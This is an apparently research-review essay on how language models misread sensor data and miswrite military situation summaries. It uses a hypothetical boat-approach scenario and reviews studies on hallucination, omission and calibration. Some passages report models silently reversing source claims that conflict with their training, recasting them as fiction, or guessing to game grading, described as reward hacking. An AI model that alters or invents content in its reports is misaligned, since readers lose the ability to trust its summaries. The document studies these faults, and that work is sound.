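Long inputs add another difficulty. A radar that updates 100 tracks every ten seconds produces 6,000 rows in ten minutes, or 240,000 tokens at 40 tokens a row. Most of the rows are nearly identical. Software may cut off the excess, or the model may give too little weight to the one row that matters. *TimeSRL* (2026), a study of behavioral data, notes that general language models are not optimized for long numeric records and may rely on unreliable numerical cues.

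In *MMTA* (2026), one open model ran out of memory on every sample in AgiBot, a set with long sensor series. Two proprietary models almost always produced an answer, but scored about 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model can therefore process a long series and still misread it, though these scores do not separate forgotten facts from other errors.

### Pictures from the air

Wu and colleagues tested 22 general-purpose models on drone images. The test is hard partly because the objects are small, with about 90 percent of the relevant regions filling less than 1 percent of the image. The questions were multiple choice, and the people the models were compared with could zoom in.

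| Task | Best general-purpose model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a marked object and its features | 93.7% | 98.2% | 25% |
| Find the same object in another picture | 51.7% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Count objects of one kind | 39.1% | not tested | 25% |
| Judge heading, turn or relative position | 36.4% | 95.6% | 25% |

In tests by Wu and colleagues, models were much better at identifying objects than at determining where those objects were going, and their errors were systematic. Of the five models examined closely, three mistook more than half of upward vehicle headings for downward ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, answered "straight" in at least 60 percent of cases whatever the real movement was, and it recognized about one in 20 U-turns. When models had to give a count without answer options, they usually undercounted.

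Errors in judging direction matter most for the boat, because only a drone camera shows its turn at 14:06. If a language model replaced the detector, it might report that the boat kept going straight. However, the test on direction used vehicles and pedestrians, and a boat's wake can make its course easier to see, so the results apply only loosely to boats.

The choice of supplier also matters. Grok 4.3 had the lowest overall score, 45.5 percent, of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested through commercial interfaces, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 66.1 percent. Maven's users reportedly like Grok for its speed. The Pentagon may use other versions, and neither model is the newest in its family.

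### Humanity's First Exam

An average score also doesn't show how often a model gets the same kind of question right one time and wrong the next. To measure this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. The questions are easy for people and come in 136 families of four close variants. They asked 18 models each question six times, without tools. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions.

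This standard is demanding because even a model with an independent 99 percent chance of success on each try would succeed on 16 tries in a row only 0.99¹⁶, or 85 percent, of the time. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of single tries correctly but averaged 85.8 percent on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families.

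Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Many errors were small, such as a count off by one. Models repeatedly made mistakes with partly hidden objects. A language model classified the errors by cause, so the shares are approximate, although a second model produced nearly the same figure for visual errors.

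Asking a model the same question again would expose only some of its mistakes, because about half of the shortfall across the models came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant of a question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the writing, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on single tries. The test also leaves out clock errors, because none of the questions they wrote on dates and times passed their quality checks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

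### An offline system for air operations

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a system for Brazilian Air Force analysts who work without an internet connection. The system searches technical manuals, sends the relevant passages to a language model and gives the source of each answer. It sends at most five passages to keep the model from overlooking a fact in a long input. It can also accept reconnaissance images.

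The experiment covered much less than the design. Three language models took a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, based on an Air Force manual for identifying electronic equipment. They received no radar tracks, video or live data, and the researchers did not score them on any image. Four image analysts took the same test and could consult the manual.

Three analysts answered all ten questions correctly, and the fourth got eight. The best model also got eight, which matched only the lowest analyst's score, although Dantas and colleagues write that the system matched the human score. The model took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5. One small model got five answers right when it had to justify them and seven when it gave only a letter. With ten questions, a difference of two could easily be chance.

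The analysts also wrote a report on an image of an electronic target, which they rated as mentally demanding. They did this without AI because the researchers plan to test AI-assisted work later. The study therefore provides a little evidence about looking up facts in a manual and none about reading sensor data. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a related tool that also draws on manuals, and Brazilian fighter pilots rated its answers.

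### Do newer models and tools remove the errors?

Some of these errors have nearly disappeared. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 benchmarks. Astra matched people at reading text in images (98.1 versus 98.0 percent) and at two-dimensional spatial reasoning (96.0 versus 95.8 percent). A current model should therefore rarely miscopy a number from a clear screenshot of a track table.

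The spatial result seems to contradict the low scores on drone images. Part of the difference may be due to progress, because Wu and colleagues did not test Astra. But Rasheed and colleagues found that Astra also did badly on overhead images. When asked to mark a described object in a satellite or aerial image, it marked an area that overlapped the correct one by 26.4 percent on average, while a specialized program reached 75.5 percent. General models also have difficulty with precise distances. The best one had about 2.3 times the error of a specialized program at reconstructing a three-dimensional scene.

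More reasoning mainly helps models with numbers and text. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort. At low effort, the share of task families it got fully right fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision tasks. A staff that sets a model to answer quickly may therefore get arithmetic errors that the model would avoid at a slower setting, though the slower setting would do little to improve its reading of drone video.

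A calculator or a program that the model writes itself can do the arithmetic. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) tested the use of code with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* On one set of questions, the model scored 65.3 percent from the raw numbers, 70.4 percent with access to them only through code, and 78.0 percent with both. A weaker model did worse with code alone than with the raw numbers.

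Using code changed the kind of error the models made. Across the models and question sets, answers that used an unsuitable overall approach fell from 33 to 10 percent, while answers that used a reasonable approach but the wrong method or threshold rose from 7 to 24 percent. One model measured a wave by counting how often it crossed zero and missed a later change in its pattern. In another attempt, the model guessed after repeated code errors. Both models are open ones that trail the current leaders, so the rates are probably too high for today's best systems, but any model that uses code still has to choose the right calculation.

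Ordinary code can correct many errors in a language model's totals, but it can't count objects the model left off its list. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes in an artificial picture, then gave totals in the same answer that added up to 188. Counting the listed items with code reduced such errors by 71 to 84 percent for the two models tested this way. On aerial images the gain was small and not statistically significant, because the models had omitted objects from their lists.

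Giving a model several steps and tools for examining an image also helps only partly. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), this reduced misidentified objects, misread orientations and misjudged distances by about a fifth each. It had almost no effect on how often models assumed that two things overlapping in an image were lined up in space.

Specialized training and programs improve results more on overhead images. After Wu and colleagues trained a small model on drone pictures, its accuracy on vehicle headings rose from 34.8 to 77.7 percent. It still scored only 50.9 percent across all questions on heading, turning and position, far below people. Rasheed and colleagues report that a dedicated program for locating objects can substantially improve a general model's results on satellite and aerial images.

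A tracking program would prevent several of the boat errors, since it stores track numbers, units and times in fixed fields and can calculate the closest approach. It would give 5.4 miles for course 330°. If a language model had misread the drone picture and entered 270°, the program would calculate correctly from the wrong course and show the boat heading straight into the harbor.

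## What goes wrong when many reports become one summary?

A language model can read every number correctly and still write a false summary. To turn eight reports into three sentences, it must select facts, determine which reports concern the same object, and connect the facts with words such as "then", "because" and "confirmed". Each step can add an error that none of the reports contains. No armed force has published a count of these errors, so the evidence comes from hospitals, disaster relief and general benchmarks.

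### A bad summary and a good one

Suppose a model receives the eight reports on the boat and writes this at 14:06:

> A fishing vessel with a weapon on deck is heading for the harbor at 24 knots, as radar and the coastal station both confirm. It switched off its transponder to hide its approach. The crew then radioed: "Nearly there, get ready."

| Wording | Fault | What the reports support |
|---|---|---|
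| "a weapon on deck" | Invented fact | A long object, which an image program labeled "weapon" with a score of 0.40 |
| "fishing vessel … at 24 knots" | Two objects possibly merged | A fishing vessel at 12 knots and radar track 417 at 24 knots, with no report linking them |
| "both confirm" | Invented link | One radar track, which the station's message repeats |
| "switched off … to hide its approach" | Invented cause | No transponder signal since 14:02, for unknown reasons |
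| "The crew" | Invented link | An unidentified voice |
| "then radioed" | Wrong order | A voice at 14:01, while the transponder was still working |
| "is heading for the harbor" | Omission | A turn to course 330° by 14:06 |

The merger is the hardest of these to judge. If the fishing vessel doubled its speed at 14:03, it would have been exactly where the radar found track 417 a minute later, so it is reasonable to guess that they were the same boat. But a second boat could also have been there, and the drone camera showed an open boat that nobody had matched to the transponder. A summary that treats this guess as fact assigns one boat the fishing vessel's identity, the radar track's speed and the possible weapon from the drone picture.

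A better summary keeps the times and leaves the open questions open:

> 14:06: The drone shows that the boat has turned to course 330° and is no longer heading toward the harbor. Its deck is not visible. Radar track 417 was 7.0 miles out at 14:04, inbound at 24 knots, and the coastal station's message is based on the same track. A fishing vessel, inbound at 12 knots, sent its last transponder signal at 14:02. It is unclear whether this is the same boat. At 14:01 the drone showed two people and a long object, which software labeled "weapon" with a score of 0.40. Also at 14:01, an unidentified voice said, "Nearly there, get ready."

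This version puts the newest and most important fact first, but it is longer. At four words a second, the officer needs about 22 seconds to read it, compared with ten for the bad version.

### The same faults in emergency calls

Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tested summaries of urgent phone calls that resemble radio traffic. In these calls, a doctor at a smaller hospital arranges to transfer a patient with a suspected heart attack by speaking with a Vanderbilt cardiologist. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used software to transcribe 31 recorded calls and GPT-4o to summarize them. Two physicians then compared each summary with the recording.

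The physicians rated the summaries 4.6 out of 5 on average. Outright inventions were uncommon, but several times a summary listed a drug as given when a caller had said only that it was ready or under consideration. Two of the 31 summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven included inferred times that nobody had mentioned. The physicians complained more often about omissions, such as laboratory results and relevant medical history.

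They also marked some medically sound inferences as hallucinations. In one case, the caller mentioned confusion and cirrhosis, and the model inferred a brain condition caused by liver failure. A doctor might find that inference useful, as a watch officer might with "possibly armed". But a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether someone reported it or the model inferred it.

The study is small, it lacks human-written summaries for comparison, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The physicians gave identical ratings only 62 percent of the time.

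Small language models mixed up similar items in reports on operations to remove blood clots from the brain. According to *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, four small models hallucinated at rates of 23 to 25 percent. In 45 percent of these hallucinations the model gave the wrong side of the body, and in another 31 percent it gave the wrong reopened vessel. The reports repeat similar terms for sides and vessels, and the models probably combined them incorrectly. Track numbers and ship names repeat in much the same way, though larger models may confuse them less often.

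### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure two different errors in a summary. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that are supported, so it falls when the summary adds unsupported claims. Recall is the share of the facts the reader needed that the summary reports, so it falls when the summary leaves needed facts out.

The bad boat summary makes about ten claims, depending on how one divides the sentences. The reports support two of them, the speed of 24 knots and the words on the radio, so its precision is about 20 percent. Suppose the officer needed five facts: the turn, the fast approach up to 14:04, the possible weapon, the silent transponder and the intercepted message. The better summary reports all five, so its recall is 100 percent.

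The one-sentence summary "Radar track 417 was 7.0 miles out at 14:04, inbound at 24 knots" is entirely correct, so its precision is 100 percent, but its recall is only 20 percent because it contains one of the five needed facts. An officer who read it at 14:06 would still expect a fast boat at the harbor. A longer summary that reported the five facts as five claims and added five guesses about the crew's intentions would have 100 percent recall but only 50 percent precision. Neither score measures style, so all of these summaries could be equally fluent.

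Both scores depend on decisions people make beforehand. Someone has to list the needed facts, and a plain count gives the turn no more weight than the silent transponder. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, clinicians helped define the required items before the scoring. The study counts an omission only if the patient's record contains the item, so a model loses no points for information nobody recorded. It also separates unsupported assertions, which have no basis in the record, from contradictions, where the summary conflicts with the record.

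Precision also depends on what counts as support. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, plain-language summaries by human experts had a hallucination rate of 40.6 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for scientific summaries by models. The experts had probably added explanations for lay readers, which an automatic check against the source counted as errors. The two sets also came from different collections, so the figures do not show that the models wrote better. The same kind of check would penalize an analyst for adding useful local knowledge to a report.

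### How small errors add up

Suppose a summary contains 30 claims, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. The summary then has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). An officer who reads ten such summaries during a watch has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

A hallucination rate of one percent per sentence is realistic. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences to assess model-written medical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent, and judged that 44 percent of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If hallucinations occurred independently at these rates, a 30-sentence note would have a 36 percent chance of containing at least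 one, and an 18 percent chance of containing one that could affect diagnosis or treatment.

However, errors are often correlated. A model that mistakes two boats for one may then report the wrong speed, crew and motive for that boat. If errors always came in threes, the same 1 percent rate would affect only about 10 percent of 30-claim summaries, but each of those would contain three errors that seemed to support one another.

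Staffs also summarize summaries, as when a watch team's hourly notes become a daily report. If each of three stages keeps 90 percent of the needed facts it receives, the last reader gets 0.9³, or about 73 percent. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training models to keep a running summary, explains that the model sees only its previous summary and the newest input, so a relevant detail it drops is lost unless it appears again. In the boat example, a model that dropped the long object from its running summary at 14:01 could not recover it at 14:06, because the deck was no longer visible.

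Merging reports can increase hallucinations as well as omissions. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a finding by Ou and Lapata that hallucinations can increase when a model summarizes parts of a long text and then combines the summaries in layers. Their remedy was to go back to relevant passages of the original text at the later stages.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had models translate short English texts into another language and then back into English, for up to 100 rounds. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell on a passing car. Llama 3.1, a small model, translated the item into Thai and back. After ten rounds, a bus was fined in the translation, and after 100, a small car received compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion. Facts survived much better when the other language was French or German. Stricter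 instructions and less random word choice also reduced the damage.

No staff passes a report through 100 translations, and current models translate better than these did, but the damage may come early. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly paraphrased statements about science, and most of the change in how certain the statements sounded happened in the first rewrite. A single pass through a model, like the one that turned a chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship into a standard intelligence report, can therefore be enough to change how certain a claim sounds.

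### Situation reports on three storms

The most detailed comparison of model-written and professional reports comes from disaster relief. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, October 2026) evaluates 121 situation reports by humanitarian organizations and 261 by language models. A situation report is a dated, attributed document that gives responders needs, actions, gaps and key figures. The main results concern Cyclone Idai in 2019 and Hurricanes Irma and Maria in 2017. Smaller sets cover an earthquake in Mexico and floods in India.

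Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports. For each day, they received up to 400 English-language Twitter posts about the disaster. One set of instructions was general, and another listed 15 types of information to include, such as casualties, shelter, access and sources. Kumar had used a model to help draw up this list from the 56 professional reports on Idai.

Other language models then served as judges, scoring each type of information in each report as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1). Four judges scored the Idai reports and two scored the rest. Kumar also scored 100 items by hand without seeing the judges' scores. Kumar agreed with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 91 percent of these items and with the other three judges on 79 to 86 percent.

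By this measure of coverage, the best machine reports on Idai matched the professional ones. Gemini gave them 0.827 on average and the professionals 0.821, a difference well within chance. The other three judges put the professionals ahead. The figures inside the reports were another matter:

| | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that the machine reports reproduced | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
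| Official casualty figures that they reproduced | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Machine figures that also appeared in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Machine figures that also appeared in official reports | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.3% |

The models therefore copied most of their numbers from the posts rather than inventing them. Most official figures were missing from the summaries because people had not posted them, so a stronger model could not have recovered them from the same input. A program matched the numbers, and it could mistake a coincidence for a match. In a manual check of 25 official figures that the program had found in the posts, only four had the same meaning there. The program was more reliable about absences. Of 50 official figures it had declared missing, 45 were in fact missing from the posts.

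The machine reports also gave the date of their information, the issuing organization and the report's number less often than professional reports did. This gap appeared in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge and ranged from 0.20 to 0.46 on the 0-to-1 scale. A reader of such a machine report would find every expected heading but might not learn how old the numbers were.

Some of the study's weaknesses favored the machines. The judges saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off more than half of the professional reports on the three storms. When Gemini judged 12 of these at full length, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machines' lead on Idai. The DeepSeek model that helped create the list of 15 types also wrote some of the reports. Other choices favored the professionals, whose Idai reports were the source of the list. Kumar was the only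 human marker, and no relief workers tested the reports in use.

Disaster reports and military reports both combine many incomplete messages about a changing situation, both need times and sources, and readers of both rely on them when committing people and equipment. Military summaries probably have the same gap between coverage and content, since one could fill every heading of a standard format and still lack a reliable position or time.

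The low share of official figures probably does not carry over to military summaries, because the professionals had assessments from the field while the models had tweets. A military model might have the same radar tracks and messages as the staff. The disaster reports also covered whole days rather than minutes, and a relief agency does not usually face an enemy who plants false reports.

### How often do models add unsupported statements?

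In November 2025 Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, published a new version of its widely used ranking of language models. The models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, with instructions to use only the given text and infer nothing. A detection program then scores each summary. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a different check, in which a judge model first reads other summaries of the same text in which people have marked errors. Its verdicts match human judgments much more often than those of ordinary detection programs do.

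*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tests summaries of conversations, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes test questions about people or things that do not appear in the supplied documents.

| Test | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | A summary that scores below 0.5 on the detection program | 3.3% of summaries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |
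| *DIAL-SUMMER* | At least one hallucination in a summary | 70.3% of 192 summaries |
| *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* | An invented answer about something not in the documents | 0% for GLM-4.5 with 32,000 tokens, 96.3% for Granite-4-Tiny with 128,000 |

These percentages measure different things, so one cannot rank the tests by them. A rate per summary is naturally higher than a rate per claim. If one false claim made a whole summary count as wrong and errors were independent, a 10 percent rate for 30-claim summaries would mean that only 0.35 percent of claims were false. Medical studies have the same problem. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent.

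In Vectara's test, models hallucinated more when summarizing long articles and technical ones, such as a manual for an electronic device. In the retrieval test, most models made up more information as the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Ten minutes of radar rows can exceed 200,000 tokens, as shown in the previous section.

Stronger models did not always do better on Vectara's test. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10 percent, well above the small Gemini model's. They may draw more inferences, which the test's instructions forbid, but Vectara did not test that explanation. The detection program also makes mistakes, and the FaithJudge poster reports that such detectors perform poorly on difficult cases. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the figures describe earlier models better than those in Maven today.

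### Why do models add what the reports do not contain?

The influential paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' false statements to training and grading. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper proves that after the first stage of training, on existing text, a model's rate of false statements will be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether statements are valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

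Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 40 percent chance of naming a boat's type correctly therefore scores 0.4 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 points, and abstaining would score higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty.

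The inferred times in the hospital summaries fit this account. The instructions required the number of minutes since the chest pain began, and the model sometimes supplied a figure that the callers had not given. A military form with a mandatory field for vessel type might lead a model to guess in the same way.

Critics reply that better grading would not remove the cause of the errors. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model has no internal representation of truth, so rewards can make it guess less often but cannot connect its words to the world. Others cite a proof, explained in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), that every language model must be wrong about some inputs. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output on chosen inputs. It rules out a model that is correct on every possible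 task, but it gives no error rate and does not show that summaries of eight short reports must contain errors.

The incentive account also leaves open how much of the problem comes from motive and how much from ability. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing how a model answers questions about obscure but real facts with how it answers questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve almost nothing in either case, so a difference in its behavior would have to come from something other than ability.

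Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models can also err when they have the necessary information, because a common association from training can outweigh a decisive detail in the input. For example, when a person wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away, many models advise walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there too. On 500 everyday questions of this type, Gemini erred in 3.6 percent of cases, GPT in 8.8 percent, Claude in 16.2 percent and DeepSeek in 36.4 percent. For the boat, the familiar pattern of a fast attack on a harbor could outweigh a single report of a turn.

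Their mathematical model assumes that the input does not change the relative weight of the two competing associations, which is a strong assumption for a summarizer that has the reports in its prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that models usually follow a supplied text. Four of the five models tested did so in at least 94 percent of cases when nothing else in the prompt activated their competing knowledge. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that summarizers often attend to the right part of the source and then infer more than it supports. "Armed" and "to hide its approach" fit that description better than the idea that the model ignored the reports.

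Researchers disagree most sharply about whether safety training makes models more faithful to the facts and to their sources. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on people's preferences reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found that such training can make summaries less faithful. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe, and had 22 model versions summarize them. Every safety-trained model reported claims that agreed with those beliefs more faithfully than claims that didn't. The gap ranged from about 4 to 32 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

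Some models refused to summarize a claim they had learned to reject, some recast it as fiction, and some reported its opposite without flagging the change. In one version of the Tulu 3 model, preference training raised the share of these silent reversals from 6 to 47 percent on documents about sensitive topics. Larger models did worse when asked to reason first, and instructing models to stay faithful to the source did not solve the problem.

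The two findings are compatible, because a model trained not to repeat falsehoods may also alter a source that contains one. In military work this is a fault, since the reader needs to know what an enemy broadcast said even if it was false. Zahraei and colleagues tested invented institutional documents rather than intercepts, and the models were almost completely faithful on subjects they had no firm belief about. Models should therefore be less likely to alter a radar track in this way than a propaganda message.

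## Does the summary show how uncertain the picture is?

A summary can get every fact right and still mislead its reader about how certain those facts are. In quizzes that ask for a probability with each answer, the best language models give fairly reliable figures. But when models rewrite a cautious text, they often turn "possible" into "is". This evidence comes mostly from quizzes, science articles and hospital records. The main military evidence is WARBENCH, a test from March 2026 in which models made much worse decisions when their reports contradicted each other. It used written scenarios, not live feeds.

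### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a system attaches a confidence figure to each of 300 statements about boats, and someone later checks each one against ground truth. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stated confidence | Statements | True | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 65 | 15 points |
| 95% | 100 | 75 | 20 points |

The system is well calibrated at 60 percent and overconfident above that. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, about 12 points here, is called the expected calibration error. A low error does not make the confidence figures useful. Because 198 of the 300 statements were true, the system could have attached "66 percent" to every statement and had no calibration error. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a constant figure gives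 right and wrong answers the same score. An officer could not use it to decide which statement to check first.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here p is the stated probability, y is the outcome and n is the number of statements. A statement made with 80 percent confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. In the 80 percent row, 65 percent of the statements were true, so the row averages 0.25. If the system had stated 65 percent for each of them, the average would have been 0.23, the lowest any single figure could give. The Brier score therefore rewards honest estimates, but it also improves when a system is right more often, so it measures a mixture of accuracy and calibration.

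### How well do models state their confidence?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, specific words from well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

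| | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 6.9 points | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 8.6 points | 82.7% |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 5.3 points | 70.5% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 6.7 points | 76.6% |
| Random guesses, stated at 25% | 0.188 | 0 points | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 34.4 points | 55.3% |

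Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right. Flash-Lite did worst because it gave most answers a confidence of either about 25 percent or more than 80 percent, with little relation to whether they were right. It is a small, fast model that a staff might choose to save time. Even smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, can run on a laptop in the field. They report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, according to research cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

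The good scores are encouraging, but each question asked for one short answer from four options. A summary contains many claims, and a model that can rate one answer well may not rate 30 claims equally well.

### Probability words and the US standard

Most summaries express doubt in words such as "likely". US intelligence agencies have a common standard for these words. The National Intelligence University traces it partly to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which expressed confidence without explaining it. A war followed, and searchers did not find the weapons. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate how well their reports expressed uncertainty.

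The standard for expressing uncertainty in US intelligence reports is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The 2007 version required reports to state how confident analysts were in a judgment and to explain why. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also lists terms for likelihood and assigns a range of probabilities to each.

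| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood (how probable an event is) from confidence (how good the evidence for the judgment is). Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence. They must also describe the age of their sources and distinguish information from assumptions. For the boat, a model could write: "The boat is unlikely to be armed. Confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one image from 14:01." "Unlikely" fits the image score of 0.40 only if that score can be read as a probability. The directive applies to the analytic products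 of intelligence agencies, so a watch team's quick summary may fall outside it.

A survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, published by the CIA, reported satisfactory agreement on the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but not "possible". Even "likely" can be misunderstood. In an older study cited in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of people's answers about the probability it conveys ranged from 55 to 85 percent.

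Language models interpret expressions of probability much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 such expressions into numbers. The models ranked them in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. So if one model described a 40 percent chance as "possibly armed" and a second converted the phrase back into a number for a risk display, the display might show about 50 percent.

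Models have more difficulty choosing the words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to read simulated output from a prediction program and pick phrases for how likely an event was and how certain the prediction was. This resembles a summarizer passing on a detector's score. The models usually picked the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models the exact statistics did not solve the problem. Seven of the nine were open models, most of them small. All the simulated predictions were fairly precise, so the models had only modest differences in certainty to describe.

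A model could still be useful if it used "probably" in its own way but always for the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models were this consistent across 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it. The confidence behind a given phrase varied from one set of questions to another. The models mainly distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones. Without the unhedged sentences, the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking of phrases fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect. "Probably" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in a summary of radar data than in a summary of intercepts.

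### What training does to expressed doubt

Much of the training used to improve models' reasoning rewards only correct final answers. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average whether it states 60 or 95 percent confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that such training harms calibration and proposed subtracting the Brier score from the reward. The model would then average 0.36 points if it stated 60 percent and 0.24 if it stated 95 percent. In tests, this reward improved calibration.

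Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also found that ordinary reward training makes models overconfident in wrong answers. But they argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict, because the adjustments that raise accuracy can work against those that reduce calibration error. Their method trains the two separately, and it improved calibration on mathematics and programming tasks without losing accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by contrast, proves that a combined reward yields models that are both accurate and calibrated. Both may be right if the proof describes the best end point of training and the conflict affects the steps toward it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

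Signals inside a model are often a better guide to its reliability than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflated confidence to a small group of internal components and suggests that later training, including training on people's preferences, may increase it. Using these signals to correct a model's output requires access to its internals, which commercial suppliers often do not provide.

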